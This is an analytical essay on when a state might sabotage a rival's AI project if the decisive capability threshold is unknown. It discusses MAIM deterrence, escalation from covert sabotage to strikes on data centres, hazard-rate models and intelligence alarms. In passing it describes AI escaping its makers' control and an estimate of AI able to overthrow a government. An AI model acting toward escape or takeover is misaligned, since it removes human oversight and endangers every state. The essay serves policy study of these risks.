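# When to sabotage a rival's AI project if no one knows where the decisive threshold is, or whether there is one

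## What is a decisive AI threshold, and why would a rival sabotage a project before it gets there?

A decisive AI threshold is a level of artificial intelligence capability that would give the first state to reach it lasting dominance over its rivals. Nobody knows where such a threshold lies, or whether one exists. Still, leaders who believe in it and see a rival approaching it have a reason to sabotage the rival's AI project before it gets there. Sabotage, in the broad sense, means any deliberate action to slow, damage or stop a project, from covert disruption to open military attack. A state considering sabotage risks either waiting until the rival has already won or acting too soon and starting a war over a project that would never have given the rival lasting dominance.

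### What a rival has to fear

Strategists call the position beyond the threshold a decisive strategic advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) defines it as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. The permanence matters most, because states often tolerate stronger rivals but are less likely to tolerate a lead they can never close.

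Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, describe how AI might produce such a lead and distinguish two degrees of military advantage. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while their nuclear deterrent stayed intact. A "strategic monopoly" would also remove that deterrent, for instance through AI that could locate hidden submarines and mobile missile launchers, or through missile defences good enough to stop a counterstrike. In their account, superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, matters mainly because it would let a state invent new weapons faster than anyone else.

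The route that worries them most is an "intelligence recursion", fully automated AI research in which AI systems build their successors. A country with a small lead at the start of a recursion could have an enormous one by the end, because its research would speed up while everyone else's did not. Other states may also fear that the rival will lose control of what it has built, since humans would oversee very little of the work. An AI that escaped its makers' control would endanger every other state as well. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that even allies would then have cause for grave concern. Patell and Guest explore how the United States might convince its adversaries that it would never use AI to threaten their survival, but an adversary who was fully convinced would still have reason to fear that the United States would lose control of its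 AI by accident.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts the military half of this argument. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AI will not give any state a reliable way to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a single strike. Nobody can rehearse such an attack in the real world, and the defender can answer with decoys, randomised movements and systems cut off from outside networks. Patell and Guest likewise find it "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage is possible. But Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, argues that stability depends less on the real distance to the threshold than on what leaders believe about it. That seems right as an account of why a state would attack, though the real threshold still matters to whether the attack was a mistake.

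### What sabotage can achieve

Sabotage can delay a project or end it, and delaying it is much easier. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the owners of a wrecked data centre can rebuild it or move the work elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja expect more damage because they think the supply chains for the best AI hardware are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for "months or years". To end a project for good, the saboteur would have to keep attacking it, do damage on the scale of a war, or frighten the rival's government into giving up.

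Delay is useful in itself because it gives the saboteur time to catch up or negotiate. But sabotage risks retaliation, and a state that has been attacked once will protect itself better against the next attack. That protection takes money and effort away from research, so the threat of sabotage alone may slow a project somewhat.

### The MAIM proposal

Hendrycks and colleagues published their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in March 2025. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power could attack without being destroyed in return. Their central claim is that states will preventively sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance because it threatens them. A government that expects this has good reason not to make the bid. They argue that AI powers are already in this position, because large AI projects are fairly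 easy to damage, and that governments should try to keep the arrangement stable, but they do not advocate attacks.

The threat is an escalation ladder. A state begins with espionage, then moves to covert sabotage, which degrades the rival's work without showing who did it. Overt cyberattacks come next, and physical strikes on data centres are the last resort. Higher steps generally delay the rival longer, but they demand more of the saboteur and are harder to deny. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another about these steps in advance and to build AI facilities far from cities. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which would be dangerously unstable.

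MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence in a way that matters greatly for timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, and a missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, whereas under MAIM a state acts on its judgement of someone else's research. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this, and say that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since a state would disrupt a project whenever it saw an imminent threat. The proposal therefore depends on a rival being able to recognise a dangerous project and act before it nears completion. According to *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, stopping AI by force requires some level of progress that outsiders can detect and interrupt, and interrupting it there must actually prevent the smarter-than-human system.

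Hendrycks and Khoja think the condition holds, because on most projections a recursion would need months or years to produce superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure, because a state might conceal its project, and even if it worked in the open, outsiders might be unable to tell how dangerous the system was. They also doubt that states could agree on red lines, meaning acts that would bring a response. In a later essay, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney shows how much the argument for MAIM depends on the speed of progress. If AI advances too fast, the rival notices too late. If it advances too slowly, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, and the rival has nothing to prevent.

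Delaney also puts rough numbers on the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months, and then about a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives roughly a 25% chance that all three happen. The numbers are one researcher's guesses, but they show how a conclusion can be improbable even when each step towards it is more likely than not.

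### Four situations

When a state should sabotage a rival's AI project depends on what it does not know. Suppose that an imaginary state, Ostria, has the leading AI project, and that the government of another, Varland, is considering sabotaging it. Suppose also that a single score measures AI capability, though no real measure is this neat, and that Ostria gains five points a month.

With a **known threshold**, both governments know that a score of 100 is decisive, and Varland's spies correctly report that Ostria is at 70. Varland has six months before Ostria reaches 100, and can plan backwards from that date.

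**Location uncertainty** means not knowing what level of capability would be decisive. Varland still knows that Ostria's score is 70, but its advisers place the decisive score anywhere between 75 and 200. Ostria could reach it in one month or in more than two years. Better spying would not help much, because Ostria's own engineers do not know the decisive score either.

**Position uncertainty** means not knowing how far the project has advanced. Everyone now agrees that a score of 100 is decisive, but Varland's estimates of Ostria's score run from 50 to 95, so Ostria could be anywhere from one to ten months away from the threshold. This time Ostria's government knows the answer. It could reveal its score, hide it or lie about it, and Varland could try to steal it.

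The last possibility is that there is **no threshold**. Ostria stands at 70 and Varland at 60, and Varland loses a little trade, influence and military weight with each further point of the gap. There is no score at which it loses everything at once. Delaney's view is close to this. He writes that superintelligence has no discrete threshold at which arriving a week earlier brings supremacy, and that the gap in capabilities is what counts. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves grant that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work, has no clear finish line. Varland could still end up hopelessly behind, but it would fall behind gradually, and no month would give it a stronger reason to act than the month before.

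Real governments probably face a mixture of location and position uncertainty. Patell and Guest list three things that America's adversaries may be unsure of: whether a decisive advantage is technically possible, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy them. Doubt about the first is the most extreme form of location uncertainty, since there may be no threshold at all. Doubt about the second involves both location and position. American intentions mainly affect how much an adversary has to fear, and have less effect on when it would have to act.

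In her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps calls the uncertain period before AGI arrives the "pre-AGI zone" and considers it more dangerous than the arrival itself. Outsiders have trouble assessing AI progress because it sits in code, data and private computing clusters, whereas nuclear rivals could count missiles. She proposes moving through the zone quickly and with enough openness for others to follow, which assumes that governments racing one another would agree to be watched.

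### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preemptive attack responds to a threat the attacker believes is imminent, while a preventive attack aims to stop one the attacker expects later. Israel's 1967 strike on Egyptian forces massing in the Sinai is the textbook case of preemption, and its 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osiraq nuclear facility is a standard case of prevention. The difference matters politically because a government can justify preemption as self-defence far more easily than prevention.

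To tell the two apart, a government has to know roughly how much time it has. Under location uncertainty, Varland doesn't know this. It has only a hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that Ostria crosses the threshold now, given that it has not crossed it yet. If Varland's advisers think every score from 75 to 200 is equally likely to be the decisive one, they will put Ostria's chance of crossing at zero in the coming month and 4% in the month after. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a 4% chance of permanent defeat, two months away, is an imminent danger, and the chance keeps rising for as long as Ostria advances without crossing.

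The published debate already does not clearly separate preemption from prevention. Hendrycks and colleagues write of "preventive sabotage". Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja restate the idea, describing states that threaten to "preemptively sabotage" projects that look like imminent threats. They compare this to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear development, which on the usual definitions is closer to prevention. The distinction is hard to draw when a government cannot tell what is imminent. It can sincerely describe almost any attack as last-minute self-defence, while its target can sincerely see an unprovoked assault on ordinary research.

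### Two predictions

This uncertainty suggests two predictions about how states will behave. One is that small acts of sabotage should be frequent and not timed to any particular milestone. A state that doesn't know when to concentrate its effort may prefer to slow its rival all the time, using acts at the bottom of the escalation ladder, which take few resources and are easy to deny.

The other prediction is that a state will mistake an ordinary advance for the decisive one and openly attack a project that was years from the threshold, or that had no threshold ahead of it. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs "plausibly would drive states toward early or miscalculated escalation", though they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. Such mistakes will be hard to prove afterwards, because a successful attack destroys the best evidence of how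 far the project would have gone.

States may also do neither. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that the threat of sabotage alone would lead countries to police themselves and avoid provocative projects, though with considerable uncertainty about how likely or stable that would be. *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of an analysis by the American research organisation RAND, says that uncertainty could make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but that leaders may also avoid great risks when they cannot judge how large or near the danger is. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider preventive war over AGI unlikely in absolute terms, but relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than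 to prevent one. If so, Varland would have more reason to fear an attack from Ostria than Ostria would from Varland.

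## How does an unknown threshold change the best moment to strike?

If Varland knew exactly when Ostria would cross the decisive threshold, it would do best to wait. Suppose that a strike would end the danger for good and do Varland the same harm whenever it came. Varland would benefit from delaying that harm, and Ostria's project might run into trouble in the meantime. Waiting would also be safe, because Ostria can't cross the threshold before the known date. Varland should therefore wait until it has just enough time left to decide on a strike, prepare it and carry it out, which is its reaction time. In the earlier example of a known threshold, Ostria is six months from the decisive score of 100. If Varland needs two months to react, it should start at the end of month four, or a little sooner to allow for mishaps.

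Ostria can make the best moment to strike come earlier by protecting itself. If it will finish moving its chips into a fortified site at the end of month three, a later strike may fail, so Varland has to act before then. Concealment has the same effect, because once Ostria starts scattering its work among secret sites, Varland's chance of hitting the right ones drops with every week it waits.

Even a little hardening of Ostria's defences is enough to remove Varland's reason to wait, because waiting gains it so little. Suppose Varland would lose 20 units by striking and 100 by being defeated, and discounts the future at 5% a year. Delaying the strike by six months saves it about half a unit. If the delay also lowers the strike's chance of success by half a percentage point, Varland loses as much as it saves. Ostria is therefore in most danger when its defences are on the way but not yet in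 place.

### When the date is random

When Varland doesn't know where the threshold is, it has only a hazard rate, *h*, for Ostria crossing it, and no date to count back from. Let *L* be Varland's loss if Ostria crosses the threshold, *K* the cost of a strike that ends the danger, and *r* the discount rate. The rule derived here and its numbers are illustrations made for this text.

Compare striking today with striking a moment later. By waiting, Varland saves interest on the cost of the strike, at a rate of *rK* a year. But Ostria may cross in that moment, at a rate of *h* a year. Varland would then lose *L*, though it would no longer have to pay for a strike, so its net loss would be *L* − *K*. Waiting pays as long as *rK* is greater than *h*(*L* − *K*). Varland should therefore strike once

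*h* > *rK* / (*L* − *K*)

The rule works if the hazard never falls, because once the hazard rises above the cutoff it stays there, and every further delay does more harm than good. The rule also requires *L* to be greater than *K*, because Varland should never strike if a strike is as bad for it as defeat.

With a discount rate of 5% and a strike that costs 20, *rK* is 1. The cutoff is then 1/80, or 1.25% a year, if the loss is 100, and about 0.1% a year if the loss is 1,000. At a steady hazard of 1.25% a year, Ostria would take 80 years on average to cross the threshold, and at 0.1% it would take about a thousand. A government that stands to lose far more than a strike would cost should therefore attack even if it thinks the danger is remote.

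| Cost of the strike (*K*) | Loss if the rival crosses (*L*) | Strike once the hazard exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,000 | 0.1% a year |
| 20 | 100 | 1.25% a year |
| 20 | 30 | 10% a year |
| 50 | 100 | 5% a year |
| 90 | 100 | 45% a year |

Much of *K* is likely to be the risk of retaliation. A *K* of 20 could represent a one-in-five chance of a war as bad as defeat. Against a nuclear-armed rival the chance could be much higher, and the last row of the table shows how patient a government should then be. The possibility of failure also raises the effective *K*. If Varland can try only once and the strike has an even chance of working, it is equivalent to one that is sure to work but has twice the *K*, and the cutoff rises from 1.25% to about 3.3% a year. Strikes that only delay Ostria need a different rule, since Varland would have to repeat them.

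In the earlier example of location uncertainty, the decisive score could be anywhere from 75 to 200. The average guess of Varland's advisers is 137.5, which Ostria would reach in thirteen and a half months. If Varland knew that 137.5 was the decisive score, it could wait about a year before striking. Because it doesn't know, the danger begins when Ostria reaches 75, in one month. The hazard then jumps from zero to 4% a month, or 48% a year, which is above every cutoff in the table. Varland should therefore strike within the month, even though its average guess is still 137.5.

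Uncertainty about where a threshold lies can also be expressed as a hazard rate. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses this equivalence in a model of two firms whose research could set off a disaster that would wipe out both firms' profits. A constant hazard rate corresponds to an exponentially distributed threshold, so the next step is equally risky however far the firms have safely come. In the simplest version of the model, a firm whose rival is standing still continues as long as further progress raises its profits at a proportional rate greater than the hazard rate. Varland likewise weighs a steady gain from continuing against a chance of sudden loss.

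Fudenberg and Koh also assume that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, so it ends when the leader stops development. If that is true of Ostria, the hazard depends on how much progress Ostria makes, not on how much time passes. Varland would then have no reason to strike during a pause, provided it could see the pause and trust it to last.

### Doubting that there is a threshold

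So far Varland has been sure that a threshold exists. Suppose instead that it sees a 50% chance of one, and that if the threshold exists, Ostria has a constant hazard of 20% a year of crossing it. Varland then perceives a hazard of half that, or 10% a year.

Each quiet year should make Varland more doubtful that a threshold exists. Ten quiet years are certain if there is no threshold, but if there is one, Ostria has only about a 13.5% chance of going that long without crossing it. After such a decade, Varland should put the chance that a threshold exists at about 12%, which lowers the perceived hazard to about 2.4% a year.

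If the hazard falls over time, Varland should strike either at once or never, because the danger looks greatest today. The choice depends on whether the loss from striking is smaller than the expected loss from never striking. If the threshold exists, Ostria takes five years on average to cross it, and discounting reduces the loss of 100 to 80. Varland thinks there is an even chance that the threshold exists, so the expected loss from never striking is 40. It should strike at once if the loss from striking is 20, and never if that loss is 50.

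| When Varland strikes | Expected cost if *K* = 20 | Expected cost if *K* = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 20 | 50 |
| After 5 quiet years | 39 | 55 |
| After 10 quiet years | 44 | 54 |
| Never | 40 | 40 |

Each figure includes the chance that Ostria crosses the threshold before Varland strikes. The right-hand column shows why Varland can't rely on the earlier rule here. Varland perceives a hazard of 10% a year, which is above the 5% cutoff for a strike that costs 50, so striking today is better than striking next month, but never striking is better than either.

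Suppose a strike costs 20, and Varland should have struck at once but delayed, perhaps because its cabinet was divided. After five and a half quiet years, it should believe there is only a 25% chance that a threshold exists, and the expected cost of never striking has fallen to 20, the same as the cost of a strike. From then on it should not strike, even though the perceived hazard is still 5% a year, four times the cutoff it would use if the hazard were steady.

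Governments that are unsure about the threshold are therefore most likely to attack at the beginning, when they know least. If Varland strikes at once, there is an even chance that the project it attacks would never have become decisive. Striking would still be the right choice by Varland's own estimates, so this kind of error is hard to prevent by urging leaders to think more carefully.

### When the danger grows with capability

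Quiet years are less reassuring when the project keeps getting more capable. Suppose a threshold certainly exists, and Ostria's hazard starts at 0.1% a year and doubles annually. If Varland would lose 20 by striking and 100 by being defeated, it should strike after about 3.6 years, when the hazard passes the 1.25% cutoff. If it would lose 50 by striking, it should wait about two years longer. A loss of 50 ruled out a strike when the hazard was falling, but it only delays one when the hazard is rising.

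Hardening matters again in this case. If Ostria is going to put its project out of reach at the end of year two, Varland must strike before then or not at all. Never striking would have an expected loss of roughly 70 by that point, since Ostria is almost sure to cross the threshold eventually. Varland should therefore strike more than a year and a half early, when the hazard is still only 0.4% a year.

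Growing doubt that a threshold exists can also lower the perceived hazard while rising capability raises it. In the earlier example, the decisive score could be anywhere from 75 to 200. If there is also an even chance that no such score exists, Varland grows more doubtful of a threshold as Ostria advances without incident. But any threshold that does exist must lie in the shrinking range that remains, so each further point is more dangerous. The perceived hazard rises from 2% a month when Ostria reaches 75 to 4% a month just below 200, then drops to zero. Ten uneventful months within that range should therefore alarm Varland, although they would calm a government that believed in a constant hazard.

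Which case better describes AI depends on whether a project is still improving quickly. If it is, the rising hazard seems the better description, because the project keeps reaching levels of capability that no one has reached before. A long plateau would give outsiders a reason to relax. A project that repeats last year's performance provides little new evidence about whether a higher level of capability would be decisive.

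### Research races of unknown difficulty

Economists have long studied firms that compete to make a discovery without knowing how hard it is. These firms try to win without sabotaging their rivals, so any lesson for sabotage is an inference. But they face a similar problem, because they have to judge how likely a discovery is at any given time from what they and their rivals have achieved so far.

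*Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models a race in which a firm sees a rival succeed at an intermediate stage. The rival's success leaves the firm further behind, but it may also be good news, because it suggests that the problem is easier than the firm had feared.

Varland would react to the same news in a more dangerous way. Suppose that after five and a half quiet years it puts the chance of a threshold at 25% and has given up on a strike. Ostria then announces a breakthrough that Varland considers three times as likely with a threshold as without one. The announcement cancels out the evidence from the quiet years and raises the chance back to 50%, so a strike that costs 20 is worth making again. If governments reason like this, we should expect attacks after impressive demonstrations, even ones that bring the rival no nearer to dominance. Choi's hopeful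 reaction makes an attack less likely, because a state that thinks it can copy the breakthrough may prefer to spend its money on catching up.

Failure has the opposite effect. In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning* (1997), firms that go on without success become pessimistic, cut their research and may leave the race. Ostria could also become pessimistic and slow down, which would lower the hazard further and give Varland another reason to wait. Malueg and Tsutsui also find that the number of firms in the race affects how fast beliefs change. In the example with a 20% hazard, five quiet years with two such projects running would be as informative as ten with one, if both projects face the same unknown difficulty and their chances are otherwise independent.

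Many older models of research races are memoryless, meaning a firm's chance of success today does not depend on how much it has already learned. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, drops this assumption and finds that under some conditions the firm that is behind works to catch up. The assumption matters even more for sabotage. In a memoryless race, Ostria's past work has no effect on the hazard, so Varland would gain nothing by destroying it and could help itself only by interrupting current work. If knowledge accumulates, the hazard rises as Ostria learns, but a strike on Ostria's data centres would leave its engineers with most of what they know.

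### How much does coming second cost?

The cutoffs above depend heavily on *L*, and writers on AGI often assume that the loser of the race would lose nearly everything. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, builds this assumption into an option game, a model that treats a big irreversible decision as an investment that each player can make now or later. Two states decide when to deploy an AGI worth *V*. With probability π the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. The state that deployed it, the leader, then gets most of the value, and the follower gets a share *S*. If the AGI is not aligned, both states suffer a catastrophe of size *D*. The leader also pays a fixed cost *I*. The expected payoffs are:

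Leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

A state rushes to deploy as soon as leading is better than following. The catastrophe would harm both states equally, so its severity doesn't affect this comparison or deter either state. Deployment begins when *V* reaches *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π). Tan calls the range of values in which states deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that a bigger catastrophe widens it.

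Tan expects *S*, the follower's share of the AGI's value, to be close to zero, and some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Let the fixed cost be 10, the catastrophe 100 and the chance of alignment one half. If the follower gets nothing, states deploy once the AGI is worth 20, although the leader breaks even only at 120. That threshold for deploying rises to 40 if the follower gets a quarter of the value, and to 100 if the follower gets 40%. With equal shares, nobody has a reason to go first. The suicide region, where states deploy even though the leader expects to lose, disappears only when the follower's share reaches about 45%, so modest sharing would slow the race but not make it safe.

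The catastrophe drops out of the calculation whatever the follower's share, but only because the model also assumes that a state can't reduce the risk by holding back, since its rival will deploy just as carelessly instead. Tan contrasts this with an earlier model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the two states choose at the outset whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first.

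In Tan's model, states cannot sabotage each other. If they could, the size of the catastrophe would matter again, because a successful strike would prevent it. Suppose an AGI is worth 100 and one state is too far behind to deploy first. If the follower gets no share, this state expects to lose 50 when its rival deploys, so a strike that costs less than 50 is worth making. With a 40% share, it expects to lose only 30. Under the earlier rule, if a strike costs 20, this smaller loss raises the cutoff from 3.3% to 10% a year. A bigger share for the follower would therefore make saboteurs more patient, as well as deployers.

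The evidence that the loser would get nothing is weak. Tan relies on arguments about what superintelligence could do, and there is no earlier case to check them against. If Fearon is right that no state will be able to use AI to reliably disarm a nuclear power, the follower would keep its independence and perhaps much of its influence. But *L* does not have to be enormous for a strike to look attractive if striking would do the follower little harm. Delaney guesses that there is a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment. If we count that outcome as a loss of 100 and any other outcome as no loss, the expected loss is 70, and the cutoff for a strike that brings a loss of 20 is still only 2% a year. The cutoff does not rise much until *L* falls close to the loss from the strike.

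### How far apart are the forecasts?

A real government would have to get its hazard rate from forecasts, and in late 2026 these disagree by more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, is near the early end. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. An intelligence recursion would begin at roughly this point. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because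 of AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

The forecasting group Sentinel has moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, *'I was seriously wrong'*, 2026). Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he sees a one-in-three chance that AI could overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

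Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, he gave 2040 as his median date for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power could keep improving AI research fast enough to make perhaps ten years of progress in six months. This is close to a disagreement about whether a decisive threshold exists, since such a jump could turn a small lead into a permanent one.

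The table turns these forecasts into constant hazard rates, which is a crude way to compare them.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Implied hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028 | 38–92% a year |
| Christiano | One-in-three chance of AI able to overthrow the government within a year | 41% a year |
| Kokotajlo | Over 50% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 | Over 33% a year |
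| Erdil | About 20% chance of the same before 2029 | 11% a year |
| Erdil | Full automation by 2040, as a median | 5% a year |

All of these are far above 1.25% a year. If crossing any of these milestones meant a loss of 100 and a strike meant a loss of 20, a government should strike whether it believed Erdil or Kokotajlo. On their forecasts for 2029, the choice would differ only if the loss from a strike were between about 68 and 87. Their disagreement would therefore rarely change this decision, though it matters a great deal for many other purposes.

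The more important doubt is whether any of these milestones would be decisive. None of the forecasters predicts that one state will gain lasting dominance. The first superhuman AI researcher might belong to a company whose rivals catch up within months, or to the state that was considering the strike. If the chance that the rival gets there first and stays ahead for good is under about 12%, multiplying Erdil's 11% by that chance gives a result below 1.25%. For Kokotajlo's figure, the chance would have to be under about 4%. A government could reasonably believe the chance is that low, but it would need to be quite confident that it could survive coming second.

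The forecasts are also unstable. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo moved his median date for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. In August 2026, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given that less than a 4% chance. Erdil has also changed his forecast. In an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he thought it would take about another 30 years to automate everything that people can do remotely.

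Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts of AI progress with 18 months of results and found that nearly everyone had expected it to be slower. Superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A government that relied on the usual experts would have set its hazard rate too low and then had to raise it suddenly. That increase could make a strike look urgent even if the rival had done nothing unexpected.

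### When uncertainty hastens a strike and when it delays one

Uncertainty about when the rival will cross the threshold tends to hasten a strike, while uncertainty about whether a threshold exists can prevent one. This is partly at odds with the standard economic theory, noted by Tan, that people facing uncertainty should put off irreversible investments until they know more. Tan also notes that in some research races enough volatility leads both firms to hold back. A strike is irreversible too, but Varland may lose everything while it waits, whereas a firm that delays an investment usually risks little beyond some lost profit. Varland may also learn nothing useful in time, because the clearest evidence that a threshold exists is that Ostria has crossed it.

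Doubt about whether the threshold exists, by contrast, makes a strike less valuable. If Varland were sure that there was a threshold, with a constant hazard of 20% a year, it should strike at any cost below 80. With an even chance that there is no threshold, it should strike only at a cost below 40. Strikes that cost between 40 and 80 are therefore no longer worthwhile, but the doubt gives Varland no reason to delay a strike that costs less than 40.

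The prospect of a peaceful settlement does cause delay. Suppose the threshold is certain, the hazard is not falling, and each year a treaty or a change of government has a 15% chance of removing the danger. Varland might then never need to strike, so it adds this 15% to its discount rate of 5%. For a strike that costs 20 and a loss of 100, the cutoff rises from 1.25% to 5% a year.

Varland also has good reason to wait if it expects to learn the truth soon. Take the case with an even chance of a threshold, a 20% hazard if it exists and a loss of 20 from striking, in which Varland should otherwise strike at once. Suppose Varland will learn for certain from research in one year whether the threshold exists. If it waits, it runs about a 9% risk that Ostria crosses first, but it will not have to strike if there is no threshold. The expected loss from waiting is about 17, compared with 20 from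 striking today. Varland should be willing to wait up to about nineteen months for such an answer, and should strike at once if the answer would take longer.

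## Does not knowing how close a rival is lead to mistaken attacks?

Even if Varland knew where the decisive threshold was, it might not know how near Ostria was to it. In the earlier example of position uncertainty, Varland estimated that Ostria was anywhere from one to ten months away. If Varland acts on the shortest estimate and the longest is correct, it attacks a project that is still ten months from the threshold.

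Formal models suggest that mistaken attacks would be common if governments feared defeat much more than the consequences of attacking. Such attacks can happen even if a government's spies never raise a false alarm. But preventive war over AI seems unlikely, because attacking a nuclear power is extremely dangerous and few leaders seem to regard AI as decisive yet.

### What can an outsider see?

An outsider can see an AI project's hardware much better than its ideas. Data centres are large and use a lot of electricity, and governments already try to control where the best chips go. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) suggests that American intelligence could monitor Chinese AI by measuring data centres' energy use from grid data, tracking smuggled chips, and keeping lists of the most important organisations and researchers.

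Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that hardware is an unreliable guide to a rival's AI progress. Progress also depends on new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data, none of which satellites can photograph. He imagines American officials who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is advancing rapidly, when it is preparing a national cloud computing service. They could also miss a powerful new architecture until China already had superintelligence.

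Arnold's main example of a surprise is R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It reportedly cost far less to develop than the leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* draws a different lesson, because later analysis suggested that a simple extrapolation of past trends would have predicted the model's performance, and people still dispute its reported cost. If that analysis is right, outsiders had most of the information they needed but misread it, so better analysis would have helped more than better spying.

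Speed could be a harder problem. If progress comes in bursts, a project might go from ordinary to dangerous before an intelligence agency can notice the change, confirm it and convince a government. Arnold also expects the work to take place in many labs at once, which would strain any agency's resources. A government that feared sabotage might spread false information to make its projects look less advanced. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agent who can see how far a lab has got can probably steal its work too.

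Delaney expects China to follow American projects closely, because American security is probably too weak to prevent it. Arnold also thinks American labs are easier to infiltrate than Chinese ones, although Chinese companies increasingly release their models openly, which lets foreigners examine them. This suggests that the United States is more likely than China to overestimate or underestimate its rival's progress.

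Even a spy who read every document in Ostria's labs couldn't be sure what its AI systems would soon be able to do, because the engineers aren't sure either. David Abecassis points out in *Refining MAIM* that developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software vulnerabilities. They can also improve a model considerably after its main training, in ways they don't foresee at the start.

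### How often would an alarm be right?

Suppose Varland thinks there is a 5% chance that Ostria is near the threshold. Varland's intelligence agency raises the alarm 90% of the time if Ostria is near the threshold and 10% of the time if it is not.

In 1,000 situations like this, Ostria would be near the threshold in 50, and the agency would raise the alarm in 45 of those. It would also raise 95 false alarms in the other 950. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32%, would be right. Most alarms would be wrong, even though the agency is right 90% of the time, because harmless situations are much more common than dangerous ones.

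How often an alarm would be right depends heavily on Varland's initial estimate of the chance that Ostria was near. With an estimate of 1%, an alarm would be right only 8% of the time, and with 30%, 79% of the time. A government that believed the shorter AI forecasts of late 2026, and thought its rival was keeping pace with them, would therefore trust an alarm that a more sceptical government would dismiss.

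A 32% chance that Ostria is near the threshold may still be enough to justify an attack. Suppose Varland has to decide now, and a strike would end the danger. If Varland does nothing, it is defeated if Ostria is near and unharmed if it isn't. Varland should then strike if the chance that Ostria is near, multiplied by the loss from defeat, is greater than the loss from striking. If the loss from defeat is 100, doing nothing after an alarm has an expected loss of 32. Varland should therefore strike if the loss from striking is 20, even though Ostria is probably not near the threshold, and hold back if it is 50.

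| What the agency reports | Chance that Ostria is near | Strike if defeat is worse than a strike by a factor of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 32% | 3.1 |
| No report yet | 5% | 20 |
| All-clear | 0.6% | 172 |

In the last row, defeat would be more than 172 times as bad as a strike, so Varland should attack whatever its agency reports, even an all-clear, because the agency misses one real danger in ten. A leader who thinks a rival's AI threatens the nation's existence, and who expects to lose little from a covert cyberattack, could easily reason this way. But an open attack on a nuclear power could cause a war nearly as bad as the defeat it was meant to prevent. Defeat might then be only twice as bad as a strike, and even an alarm would not justify attacking.

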